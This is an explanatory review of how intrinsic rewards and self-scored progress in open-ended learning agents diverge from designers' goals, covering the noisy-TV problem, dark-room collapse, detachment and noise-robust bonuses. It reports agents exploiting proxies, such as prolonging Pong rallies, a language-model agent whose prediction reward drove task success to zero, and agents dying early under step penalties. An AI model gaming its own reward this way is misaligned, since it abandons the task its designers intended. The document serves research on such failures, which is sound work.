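# How self-generated progress measures in open-ended agents can diverge from intended goals

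## Open-ended agents and the progress they score for themselves

An open-ended agent is an AI system that keeps learning with no fixed end state or list of tasks, and whose goals come partly from the agent itself or from its training procedure. Such agents often run for a long time with little feedback, so their designers commonly give them a way to score their own progress, such as a bonus for surprising observations or a rule that picks the next task to practise. The score stands in for progress that nobody measures directly, so an agent can raise it without getting any closer to what the designers wanted.

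### Reinforcement learning and sparse reward

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical score. At each time step, the agent observes the *state* of its environment (a robot's position, the picture on a game screen), takes an *action* and receives a numerical *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to increase the *return*, the total reward still to come. Barto (2012) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that increasing the return can mean giving up reward now to get more later.

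Later rewards usually count for less. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard formula:

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0, only the next reward matters. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 a hundred steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return.

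A maze that gives a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else has what researchers call a *sparse* reward. An untrained agent starts out acting more or less at random. An attempt that ends one corner short of the exit scores 0, the same as one spent bumping into the first wall, so the learning rule has nothing to reinforce. If reaching the exit takes 20 correct choices among four actions each, random play succeeds about once in a trillion tries.

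Burda, Edwards and colleagues built almost exactly this maze for *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). It had nine rooms in simulated 3D, and the agent started in the room furthest from the goal. The agent could move forwards, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. When it was rewarded only for reaching the goal, it didn't find the goal in any trial. When the researchers added a reward for curiosity, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time.

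### Adding a reward from the agent's own experience

The maze's payment of 1 is an *extrinsic reward*: the designer specifies it for the task. Curiosity is an *intrinsic reward*, or bonus, which the agent computes from its own experience, such as how badly it predicted what it just saw. The usual recipe, set out for instance in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), adds the two at every time step:

r = r_e + β·r_i

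The extrinsic reward is r_e, the intrinsic reward is r_i, and β sets how much the intrinsic reward counts. Most methods use a fixed, hand-tuned β, according to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Some shrink β as training goes on. In a side experiment on five video games with sparse rewards, Burda and colleagues set β to 0.01 without tuning, and the game score improved in four of the five.

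Nothing else in the learning algorithm has to change, because it maximizes whatever reward it receives. Barto explains that the "environment" in reinforcement learning covers everything outside the learning component, including parts of the robot itself, so the machinery that produces reward can sit inside the robot's body.

It also means that the algorithm maximizes the sum, which can favour a policy that the extrinsic reward alone would not. Suppose that β = 0.01, γ = 0.99, and one spot in the maze gives a bonus of 1 at every step forever. Staying there is worth 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 1, the same as the exit is worth to an agent standing right in front of it. If the exit is several steps away, the route to it has no bonuses, and reaching it ends the attempt, the best policy under the sum is to stay put. Designers count on the bonus fading as the agent learns, but it may not.

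### What makes an agent open-ended

*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) calls an environment open-ended when it has no fixed end state, no task horizon and no terminal objective. A maze is not open-ended, because the task is over once the agent reliably finds the exit. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues, 2023) focuses on the tasks instead. Under its definition, open-ended learning requires a set of tasks that keeps growing and that the designers may not know when they build the agent, while an agent that learns many tasks from a given list is only a multi-task learner. Researchers call agents that generate their own goals and learn to reach them *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "end".

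Open-endedness has no agreed formal definition. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposed one based on an observer who watches what a system produces and tries to predict what comes next. The system is open-ended if its products are both novel and learnable. Novel means that, if the observer's knowledge is held fixed, harder-to-predict products always lie ahead. Learnable means that seeing more of the past makes the future easier to predict. Television static doesn't meet both conditions, because it soon becomes as familiar as it will ever be. The definition also allows a system to be open-ended for a limited time. Hughes and colleagues put AdA, a 2023 agent that practised in a simulated 3D world, in this class because its novelty levelled off after about a month of training.

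*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) says the field still lacks a rigorous definition and proposes its own, based on whether continual improvement in performance requires the agent to keep acquiring information at a rate that doesn't fall to zero. The disagreement matters less here than it might seem, because the problem with self-scored progress can arise under a looser definition, in which there is no final task and the goals or tasks come partly from the agent or its training loop.

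Nachkov and colleagues' own experiment illustrates this with a language-model agent. They gave a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, tools for reading and writing files and told it to propose a task for itself whenever the user supplied none. The model solved its own tasks well but chose them badly. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for recognizing perfect and square numbers, all common in its training data. If it didn't record in its memory file that a task was done, it set itself the same task on the next run. The experiment covers only one small model, and the researchers report impressions rather than counts. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) removes the instruction to propose tasks, to see whether a language-model agent starts creating and experimenting without it.

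### Three families of self-scored progress

A *self-generated progress measure* is any score of partial progress that comes from the agent or its training loop instead of from the designer's task. Most belong to one of three families, but language-model agents can also grade their own work.

Bonuses are the r_i in the formula above. Some reward surprise. For example, Burda and colleagues trained a network to predict a compressed description of the next observation and used the squared error of the prediction as the agent's bonus. Other bonuses reward novelty by counting how often the agent has been somewhere and shrinking with each visit.

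Hindsight relabeling trains the agent on a failed attempt as if the outcome it reached had been its goal. If an agent sets out for room nine but ends up in room four, its attempt is still a good example of how to get to room four. The method needs a policy that takes the goal as an input, because the same action can be right for one goal and wrong for another. Nisioti and colleagues give the example of a household robot that turns on the oven, which is good if the job is to make dinner but bad if the job is to make the house safe before a trip.

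An automatic curriculum picks or generates an agent's next training tasks based on a score of how useful they seem. Hughes and colleagues describe how AdA's training drew on some 25 billion task variants and prioritised those with the most learning potential. The reward within each task can stay as the designer wrote it, but the score controls which tasks the agent practises and which it never encounters.

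### From curiosity and boredom to a typology

The idea is older than deep learning. Barto traces it back to Lenat's AM, a 1976 program that used hand-written rules for "interestingness" to guide its search. Jürgen Schmidhuber, then at the Technical University of Munich, introduced the version that works through reward. *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) pairs a controller, which chooses actions, with a "world model", which learns to predict what the controller will observe next. The controller earns reward whenever the model's prediction is wrong. The reward shrinks as the predictions improve, and this "boredom" leads the controller to move on to something the model cannot yet predict.

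*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991), published the same year, identified a flaw in the first paper's approach. If part of the environment is random, the model keeps making errors there, so the agent keeps earning reward even though there is nothing left to learn. Later researchers called this the noisy TV problem. Schmidhuber therefore rewarded the change in the model's reliability instead of its current error, and added that term to the external reward, an early form of r_e + β·r_i with β = 1. He tested this in an artificial environment of 100 states, where some reactions were random and others fixed. The model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration. The experiment measured only this error, so it left open whether a better model helps the agent do anything else.

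Over the following years, researchers built many such schemes, with differing ideas of what "intrinsic" meant. Oudeyer and Kaplan tried to organize them in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, which extended a typology they had published in 2007. They first separated *intrinsic* from *internal*. A child who does homework to avoid punishment has an external reason. A child who does it to get a good job one day has an internal reason, but the homework is still a means to something else. Only a child who does it because the problems are fun is intrinsically motivated. For machines, they drew on the psychologist Daniel Berlyne and called a measure intrinsic if it compares pieces of information with one another and ignores what they mean. By this rule, seeking surprise is intrinsically motivated but seeking food or water is not, even though hunger arises inside the body.

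Intrinsic rewards ignore what the agent's observations mean, so the same formula can be used in a maze, a video game or a robot arm. For the same reason, they can diverge from the designer's goals. The formula contains nothing about those goals, so any match between them and the reward has to come from the environment.

Oudeyer and Kaplan sorted the measures into three classes. *Knowledge-based* measures compare what the agent predicted with what happened, and include both of Schmidhuber's. *Competence-based* measures compare a goal the agent set itself with what it achieved; one version rewards the agent for pursuing the hardest goals, another for pursuing goals at which it is getting better. *Morphological* measures depend only on the present moment, for instance on how closely the readings of several sensors move together. Few competence-based measures existed when Oudeyer and Kaplan wrote,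 but many autotelic agents now use them.

They also showed that rewarding *learning progress*, the improvement of a model's predictions or an agent's skill over time, can fail if the formula for measuring it is wrong. Suppose a robot measures progress by comparing its current average error with its average error a little earlier. If it watches a leaf in the wind and then turns to a white wall, its error drops sharply and it receives a large reward without having learned anything. To measure learning, the robot has to compare its errors in similar situations.

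### How a measure comes apart from the goal

The robot at the white wall is an example of *exploitation*, in which an agent raises a measure without making the progress the measure stands for. An employee does the same by shaking a pedometer at their desk when their employer rewards daily step counts.

In *crowding out*, the measure works much as its designer intended, but the agent pursues it and neglects the task. For example, a student with an essay due spends the week on background reading and learns a lot, but doesn't write the essay. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns of the equivalent in machines, where a bonus that persists may bias the finished policy away from the best one.

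*Misgeneralization* occurs only when conditions change. A proxy that matched the goal during training stops matching it in a new setting, but the agent still follows the proxy competently. For example, a new employee might learn to find the office by following the crowd out of the station. On the day of a football match, the employee follows the crowd just as well but ends up at the stadium.

The right fix depends on the kind of failure. A better pedometer would solve the problem of shaking it. A better measure of reading would not help the essay, because the problem there is that the reading should count for less or stop at some point. The commuter's rule looked flawless on every day anyone could have checked it, so the fix is to check it on different days.

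Each kind of failure can occur in the gap between the agent's own measure and the reward the designer wrote down, or in the gap between that reward and what the designer meant, the *intended goal*.

In their main experiment, Burda and colleagues trained agents on 48 Atari games with curiosity as the only reward, then used the game score to measure the gap between the agent's own measure and the written reward. The better of their two main variants outscored random play in 75% of the games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated as play goes on, so an agent seeking surprise keeps hitting them and collects points. But curiosity sometimes did worse than random play, and the researchers cite Atlantis and Ice Hockey as games where it explored poorly or in directions that earned no points. They explain the successes by saying that designers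 lay out games so that new sights and higher scores tend to come together. If that is right, the match between curiosity and score depends on how people design games, and there is little reason to expect it in environments that nobody arranged that way.

Those figures don't show whether the score was the right goal. Burda and colleagues mention in passing that an agent whose rewards are negative will try to end the episode as quickly as possible. A designer who sets a small penalty per step to encourage speed may therefore get an agent that dies at once. The agent has followed the written reward perfectly, so the failure comes entirely from the mismatch between that reward and the intended goal. A written reward can also fail to register success. In another of their environments, the official score measured how far a four-legged robot got along a track. A robot driven by curiosity learned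 something like walking, but it could walk in any direction, so the score was a poor measure of what it had learned.

Potential-based shaping adds a bonus to the written reward in a way that provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but if the written reward was wrong, the agent still learns the wrong thing. Some open-ended agents have no written reward. Nachkov and colleagues' language model, for example, had only a prompt that encouraged it to explore and set itself tasks. Researchers then have to compare the agent's choice of tasks directly with what its designers hoped for, and in that experiment they did so by reading what it produced.

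## Why curiosity bonuses attract agents to noise

The curiosity bonus that got Burda and colleagues' agent through the nine-room maze is the agent's prediction error. Designers use it because an agent usually predicts badly in places it hasn't explored. But an agent also predicts badly wherever the outcome is random, so the bonus there never goes away.

### How the bonus works

The bonus takes three calculations at every time step. A neural network first turns the observation into a shorter list of numbers, called its *embedding* and written φ(x). A second network, f, takes the current observation x and the action a and predicts the embedding of the next observation, x′. Once x′ arrives, the agent receives the squared distance between the prediction and the actual embedding:

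r_i = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

The second network then trains on what just happened, so the same step should earn less next time.

Burda and colleagues tried four kinds of embedding. Raw pixels worked badly in every environment, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the error. For most experiments they used two others. *Random features* come from a network with fixed random weights. *Inverse dynamics features* come from a network trained to predict which action the agent took between two successive observations. These features tend to describe things the agent can affect.

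### Why a perfect model still earns reward

The squared error is one version of a more general quantity, *surprisal*. Surprisal equals −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to what then happened. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. An outcome the model was certain of has a surprisal of 0 bits, and one it gave a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits.

Average surprisal has two parts:

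expected surprisal = H(p) + KL(p, q)

Here p stands for the true probabilities and q for the model's. The *entropy* H(p) measures how random the transition is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p, q) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero when they match. Learning can remove only this divergence. As Burda and colleagues note, an agent with a perfect model still expects a reward equal to the entropy, so it will seek out the most random transitions it can find.

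Suppose a TV has eight channels, and a button switches to one of them at random with equal probability. Even a perfect model can only give each channel a probability of 1/8, so the agent earns a bonus of 3 bits for every press, forever. In a corridor with nothing random in it, the agent might earn 8 bits on the first walk, 4 on the second, 2 on the third and so on. Its total from the corridor would never exceed 16 bits, however often it walked there, while six presses of the button would earn it 18 bits.

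Squared error behaves the same way, with variance in place of entropy. If the embedding is eight numbers, with a 1 for the channel showing and 0s elsewhere, the best prediction is 1/8 in every position, and its squared error is 7/8 on every press.

Prediction error combines *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data can remove, with *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness that no data can remove. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young et al., 2021) uses a finer division from statistics, into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the randomness of the environment, bias is the error of a model that cannot represent the truth however much data it sees, and variance here is the error that depends on which data the model has seen so far. A curious agent should look for variance, because that is the part it can reduce by learning, but it observes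 only the total error.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues checked this without an agent, using pairs of handwritten digits. If the first image was a 0, the second was the same image, and if the first was a 1, the second was a random digit from 2 to 9, giving eight possibilities, like the eight channels. A network trained on squared error learned the first kind of pair but kept producing much larger rewards for the second.

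### Fifty-four environments without a task reward

Randomness matters in practice only if agents come across it. Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments: the 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a juggling task, the four-legged robot's track, two-player Pong and two versions of the maze.

They also hid from the agents the signal that an episode had ended. In some games, such as Breakout, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score, so the signal would have given the agents information about the task. Without it, death was an ordinary transition, but the agents still learned to avoid dying because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict.

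Agents using inverse dynamics features outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, and those using random features did so in 70%. For most of training, the figures were about 71% and 67%. Random play is a weak baseline, and in a few games the agents seemed to be minimizing the score. By contrast, an agent that learned from 2,048 copies of Super Mario Bros. at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Burda and colleagues' explanation is that game designers tie new sights to progress. This fits Mario especially well, because a player has to get further in the game to see anything new.

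When a curiosity-driven agent played Pong against the computer, its games kept getting longer while its score levelled off. It had learned to return the ball, but it was maximizing the number of bounces rather than points. When curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles, the rallies became so long that they broke the emulator, the program that imitates the Atari console. The background began cycling through random colours, and the game stopped responding to the agents' actions.

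Burda and colleagues did not see agents getting stuck on randomness in their games. Mavor-Parker and colleagues later found a case of this in gameplay videos of an agent with inverse dynamics features. In Bank Heist, the player drives a getaway car around mazes and robs banks. Each time the car enters or leaves a maze, the banks move to random places. The curious agent repeatedly drove in and out while dropping dynamite, because it could not predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode.

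The trap also happened to raise the agent's score, because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, even though the share of the maze the agent covered fell sharply. When Mavor-Parker and colleagues corrected the bonus for noise, the agent covered more of the maze but scored worse. A count of games in which curiosity beats random play can therefore include games where the agent was stuck on noise and scored well by chance.

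### A television in the maze

To test the problem, Burda and colleagues put a TV in their nine-room maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. The agent still received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Without the TV, it had typically learned to reach the goal every time.

The TV slowed learning drastically for both kinds of features, but some agents that trained for long enough eventually reached the goal consistently. The goal still gave a reward, so reaching it by chance a few times may have been enough to redirect those agents towards it. How strongly a TV attracts an agent depends on how heavily the bonus is weighted against the task reward, which is a separate design choice.

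### Where the noise comes from

In Burda and colleagues' maze, the agent held the remote control, so its own actions produced the noise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* distinguishes this *action-triggered* noise from *state* noise, where the TV is already on. Some defences work only against a TV that the agent can't control. For example, inverse dynamics features can leave out a flickering screen that the agent's actions don't affect, but they may include the screen if the agent has a remote, because the screen then depends on its actions.

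State noise also has a location, so an agent can move away from it. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a 30-by-30 grid where every move has a predictable result, but the squares in the right half show random pictures. This noise affects a bonus computed from the pictures but not one computed from the agent's coordinates, so the paper tests one of its comparison methods both ways.

In *Beyond Surprise*, Le, Do and colleagues (2024) tested agents that had to find a red box in a 3D maze and could fill their view with white noise at any time. An agent with no curiosity bonus scored about 0.85 out of 1, and each of two established bonuses lowered the score. Only a bonus that Le and colleagues had designed to discount repeated kinds of surprise raised it, to about 0.9.

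Random network distillation (RND) rewards observations unlike those the agent has seen before, so it keeps rewarding white noise, which is different every time. This happens even though RND doesn't predict what an action will lead to, which should make it less sensitive to random transitions. Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders that replaced the next frame with random photographs, and found that both RND and a bonus with inverse dynamics features were vulnerable. They suggest that an agent using RND gets trapped if there are enough different images.

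Events that aren't random can also look like noise to an agent. Burda and colleagues point out that a weak model, a poor learning algorithm or an incomplete view of the environment causes the same problem as real randomness. Le and colleagues found an example in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a pyramid full of hazards. An RND agent got a high bonus in a dull, dark room because the movements of the player and a spider were hard to predict. In another of their tests, agents explored a single 3D room with three objects, no noise and no task reward. The RND agent collected fewer objects than an agent that acted at random.

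States that look like noise to an agent can be dangerous. In a small grid world where the agent had to cross lava, the average return was 0.78 without a bonus and 0.25 with RND, although results varied widely between runs. Le and colleagues say that the hard-to-predict states near the lava attracted the agents, which then died there.

A better model or a longer memory can remove apparent noise but not real noise. An agent that uses only its current prediction error cannot tell them apart, because the error is high and stays high in both cases. Bonuses that are robust to noise therefore need information beyond the current error.

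### Measuring the pull of a noisy room

In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much time agents spent with noise and how well they did at the task. Agents started in the top left corner of a four-room maze, and the goal was in the bottom right. In the bottom left room, the researchers added to the agent's observation a number that changed randomly at every step. The agent could not control this number, so it was state noise.

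The experiment compared two agents. The novelty-driven agent received the RND bonus, with a weight of 1, and a reward for reaching the goal, with a weight of 2. The other used single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning (SGCRL), which has no separate bonus. It learns an embedding of every state and heads for states whose embeddings resemble the goal's. At first, nearly all of them do. As the agent passes through places without finding the goal, their embeddings become less like the goal's, and it moves on to places it hasn't visited.

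| | RND agent | SGCRL agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success without noise | 90% | 98% |
| Fall in success with noise | about 11% | about 8% |
| Share of states visited, without noise | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Share of states visited, with noise | 0.91 | 0.36 |

The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room as the SGCRL agent, and it kept doing so after it had found the goal. The random number also added states to visit, raising the number of grid cells in the maze from 121 to 371. The RND agent visited 91% of these, which would score very well on a measure of exploration even though most of the cells differed only in a meaningless number.

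Yet the RND agent's success fell by only about 11%, not much more than the SGCRL agent's 8%. This may be partly because Bastankhah and colleagues count an attempt as successful if the agent reaches the goal at any point, so an agent can waste time in the noisy room and still succeed. The maze was also small, and the noise stayed in one room. A tighter time limit or a remote control might well have made the loss larger. The results show that a bonus can change where an agent spends its time much more than it changes the success rate, so a designer who tracks only success may miss the problem.

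In a second test, Bastankhah and colleagues replaced the noise with an extra direction. The agent could move freely in it but didn't need to in order to get from the start to the goal. After 300,000 steps, the RND agent had visited about 65% of the enlarged maze and the SGCRL agent about 40%. This is an example of crowding out rather than attraction to noise, because the RND agent was exploring new places, as its designers intended, but many of them had nothing to do with the task.

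### Agents that stay where nothing happens

Rewarding agents for avoiding surprise, instead of seeking it, can discourage them from exploring. An agent that earns reward for correct predictions has no reason to watch a noisy TV, but it can earn high reward by facing a blank wall. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes this as the dark room problem, in which an agent that minimizes surprise would stay in a dark room, where all its observations are predictable, even if exploring would be better for its survival.

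Rewarding familiarity makes sense in some environments. *SMiRL* (2019) gives an agent more reward for states that resemble those it has already experienced in the current episode. The method is for unstable environments, which change whether or not the agent acts. An agent rewarded for novelty can earn reward there just by watching, while an agent rewarded for familiar states has to learn skills that keep the environment under control. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021) tested the same method in environments with calm places. The agent stayed in empty rooms and avoided rooms with random elements, and in video games it hid from enemies when it could.

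*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports the same outcome in language-model agents. The agents carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and received 10 points for success and 0 for failure. At each step they also predicted features of the next observation, such as their location. Predictions were checked by a rule, and the agent earned 0.1 times the change in its accuracy since the previous step. These rewards could total at most 0.1 per attempt, or 1% of the reward for success.

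That looks harmless, but the training method undid the limit. Wang used GRPO, in which a model makes several attempts at the same task and learns from how each score compares with the others. The method subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose that four attempts all fail and earn 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 for prediction. After the division, their scores are about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. If the prediction rewards were ten times smaller, the scores would come out the same. (Wang's code compared individual steps instead of whole attempts, but the arithmetic is similar.)

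Whenever every attempt failed, the model could learn almost nothing except how to predict better. It drifted towards familiar, predictable states and failed more often, so the prediction reward drove even more of its learning. In models of three sizes, prediction accuracy rose to 100% and task success fell to zero, with every attempt running to the limit of 50 steps. Cutting the weight on the prediction reward from 0.1 to 0.01 didn't prevent the collapse.

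Removing the division by the standard deviation prevented the collapse. The collapse therefore required frequent failure and a training method that magnified small differences, as well as the reward for predictability. But even when the reward was safe, it brought no measurable benefit. The middle-sized model succeeded 51.6% of the time with it and 52.6% with the same training without it.

### When the bonus runs out too soon

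Noise is a problem because its bonus never runs out. Elsewhere the bonus is supposed to run out, which can also cause trouble. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes intrinsic reward as something the agent consumes, since each visit to a place leaves less of it. An agent can use up the bonus on the way to a promising area and then be unable to find its way back, a problem the paper calls *detachment*.

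In one hypothetical example, an agent starts each episode between a west maze and an east maze. It happens to explore about half of the west maze first. Because its actions are partly random, it then wanders into the east maze, finds plenty of bonus there and explores all of it. The unexplored half of the west maze still holds a large bonus, but the agent has already used up the bonus on the path that leads to it. It has probably also forgotten the route, because neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones. With no bonus left nearby, the agent's exploration stalls.

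Even if the bonus slowly grew back, the agent could explore the same two mazes in the same way and lose the frontier again, as Ecoffet and colleagues point out. Training on stored experience could help in theory, but the store would have to be very large to still contain the relevant part when the agent needed it. Their solution, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the places the agent has reached. It picks one, returns to it without exploring on the way, and then starts exploring.

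In Montezuma's Revenge, Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points without game-specific knowledge, while the best agents with intrinsic rewards had averaged about 11,500. The difference is consistent with the detachment hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because Go-Explore could also return to a place by resetting the simulator, which removes much of the difficulty of getting there.

A later paper, *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), points to another cause. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to put an object on a shelf. An agent with a bonus for rarely visited states never learned to grasp the object reliably, and it found no task reward in a billion frames of training. That was 50 times as many frames as Go-Explore used for exploration, even though both sorted states in the same way. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to *derailment*,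 in which the random actions an agent takes to discover new things also knock it off the long, precise sequence of actions it needs to get back to where it was.

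## How curiosity bonuses can be made robust to noise

A curiosity bonus should reward what the agent can still learn and ignore what is merely random, but surprisal rewards both. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that for an ideal learner, the part it can learn is exactly its information gain:

expected surprisal = information gain + entropy of the noise

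The ideal learner assigns a probability to every way the environment might work and updates these probabilities correctly after each observation. *Information gain* is the average reduction in its uncertainty about the environment's workings. On the eight-channel TV, a learner that already knows the odds of each channel gains 0 bits per press, so all 3 bits of surprisal are noise.

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, give an example in which rewarding surprisal and rewarding information gain lead to different behaviour. A machine has an alarm that will either sound once, at a time the agent doesn't know, or never sound. At startup, the agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever sound but leaves the display off permanently. Or it can play with the display, which shows random digits and colours according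 to a rule the agent already knows. For any discount factor below 1, every policy that maximizes surprisal plays with the display, while every policy that maximizes information gain inspects the machine. Better training would not help the surprisal agent, because the proof covers optimal policies.

Information gain is hard to compute because the learner has to keep probabilities over all possible environments. Practical methods are designed to remove the noise with less computation.

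### Predicting only what the agent can affect

A flickering screen would not distract a curious agent whose embedding φ left the screen out. Oh, Kim and Kim (2024), in *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), the standard form of inverse dynamics features, tries to achieve this with two networks:

guessed action = g(φ(x), φ(x′))

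r_i = ‖h(φ(x), a) − φ(x′)‖²

Training adjusts φ and the inverse model g to guess the action more accurately, so φ need not keep details that don't help with this, such as a screen that flickers by itself. The forward model h predicts the next embedding, and its squared error is the bonus.

If the agent has a remote control, the screen becomes the best evidence of which action it took. To recognize a press of the channel button, g has to compare the pictures before and after the press. φ therefore has to describe both pictures, and the agent again earns a bonus because it can't predict the next channel.

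In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du measured how much noise reduced exploration in Mountain Car, a simulation of a car in a valley. They divided the possible combinations of position and speed into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited. With inverse dynamics features, it visited 90.9% of them. When the researchers added an action that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers, coverage fell to 12.8%.

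### Predicting a fixed random function

The bonus in random network distillation (RND) is

r_i = ‖f̂(x′) − f(x′)‖²

In 2018, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* proposed training a network f̂ to copy the output of f, a network with fixed random weights, and using f̂'s error as the bonus. The paper chose this target because f's output is a deterministic function of the observation. If a TV switches randomly among eight channels, each showing a single picture, f's output for each picture stays the same, so the bonus falls close to zero once f̂ has learned all eight outputs. The paper also considered rewarding improvements in prediction instead, but described such methods as hard to implement efficiently.

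With white noise, the bonus falls only if f̂ matches f on all random images, including those it hasn't seen, which may take more training than the agent ever gets.

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec et al., 2023) compared several kinds of noise in a small maze, where the agent had no task reward and saw only the 5-by-5 grid of squares around it. RND explored the whole maze when blocks inside it moved at random, which produces only a limited number of different views. It did worse when a layer of random pixels covered about a quarter of the frames, and worst when the pixels appeared every time the agent chose to do nothing.

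How well RND handles noise depends heavily on its input. In the grid where half the squares show random pictures, *Curiosity-Critic* trained a model on each agent's data and measured its prediction error on the learnable half. The final error was 2.22 for RND computed from the agent's coordinates, 6.84 for RND computed from the pictures, and 2.35 for random exploration. A designer who knows which inputs are noisy can solve most of the problem by leaving them out, but designers often don't know.

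Le and colleagues add a memory to RND. They treat the difference between f̂ and f as a list of numbers, called the *surprise*, and train another network to reconstruct it from earlier surprises. The bonus is the reconstruction error, so a familiar kind of surprise produces only a small bonus even when the surprise is large. In their noisy maze, this raised RND's score by around 25%.

Newer novelty methods vary in how they handle noise. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) describes an agent that covered every cell of a 256-by-256 grid containing a noisy region. But full coverage doesn't show that the agent spent little time with the noise, as Bastankhah and colleagues' results illustrate. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (2026) states that its method, which aims to spread an agent's time over as many states as possible, is not well suited to noisy-TV problems.

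### Measuring disagreement between models

An agent can also train several forward models and use their disagreement as the bonus, as *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) proposed:

r_i = variance of f₁(x, a), f₂(x, a), …, f_k(x, a)

The models' predictions differ before they have trained on a transition and converge as they learn, even for random transitions. With squared error, the best prediction for the eight-channel TV is 1/8 in every position, so each model should end up there. None of them can tell which channel comes next, but the bonus disappears because their predictions agree.

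That argument assumes plenty of data. With less data, each model's estimate of the average depends on chance differences in training, so the models can disagree about noise for a long time. In Le and colleagues' maze, a disagreement bonus did no better than no bonus. It held up better in Mountain Car, where noise reduced coverage from 91.2% to 61.0%, a much smaller loss than with inverse dynamics features.

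Training many models also takes a lot of compute. The ensemble in *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had 26.47 million parameters, compared with 2.65 million for a single forward model. Jarrett and colleagues add that large ensembles are difficult to train and often converge on the same outputs too early, which would make the bonus vanish while there was still something to learn.

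### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues use a single network with two outputs, a prediction of the next observation and an estimate σ̂² of how far the prediction will miss because of randomness. Their aleatoric mapping agent (AMA) receives the error minus the estimate, averaged over the D numbers in the observation:

r_i = (1/D) · Σ [(actual − predicted)² − η·σ̂²]

The network learns both outputs from one loss. For a single number with squared error e², the loss is

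½ · e²/σ̂² + (λ/2) · log σ̂²

A large σ̂² shrinks the first term, so treating an error as noise reduces its contribution to the loss. The second term penalizes large values of σ̂². If the average squared error on a transition has stopped falling, the loss is smallest when σ̂² equals that average divided by λ. For the eight-channel TV, the squared errors add up to 7/8 on every press. With λ = 1 and η = 1, the variances also add up to 7/8, so the curiosity bonus is zero.

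Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested AMA in grid worlds of four and six rooms, where one action scrambled about half of the next observation. The scrambling greatly reduced the number of states an ordinary curious agent visited but barely affected AMA. In versions of Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders where the agent could call up random photographs, AMA beat RND and inverse dynamics features. Both did better than AMA without the noise, probably because AMA was predicting raw pixels.

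In those two games, the researchers set η to 2. At that setting, the agent would receive 7/8 − 2 × 7/8 = −7/8 per press from the eight-channel TV (before averaging), so watching would reduce its reward. Part of AMA's robustness in those games may therefore come from a penalty on randomness, which would also discourage an agent from visiting random but useful places.

A deeper difficulty with AMA is that σ̂² comes from the network's own errors. If the network is too weak to learn a predictable transition, σ̂² can include that error as well as noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not separate the two cleanly, and that its estimates may be unreliable for observations unlike those in training. This matters because a curious agent is supposed to spend much of its time on such observations.

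*Curiosity-Critic* subtracts an estimate of the error that will remain once learning has finished:

r_i = current error − c(x, a)

The *critic* c is a separate network. Each time the world model trains on a transition, the critic learns to predict the error that remains right after that update. This task should be easier than the world model's, because the critic only has to learn how hard a transition is to predict. In the grid experiment, its estimate for the random squares came within 5% of the true noise level by step 400 of 35,000.

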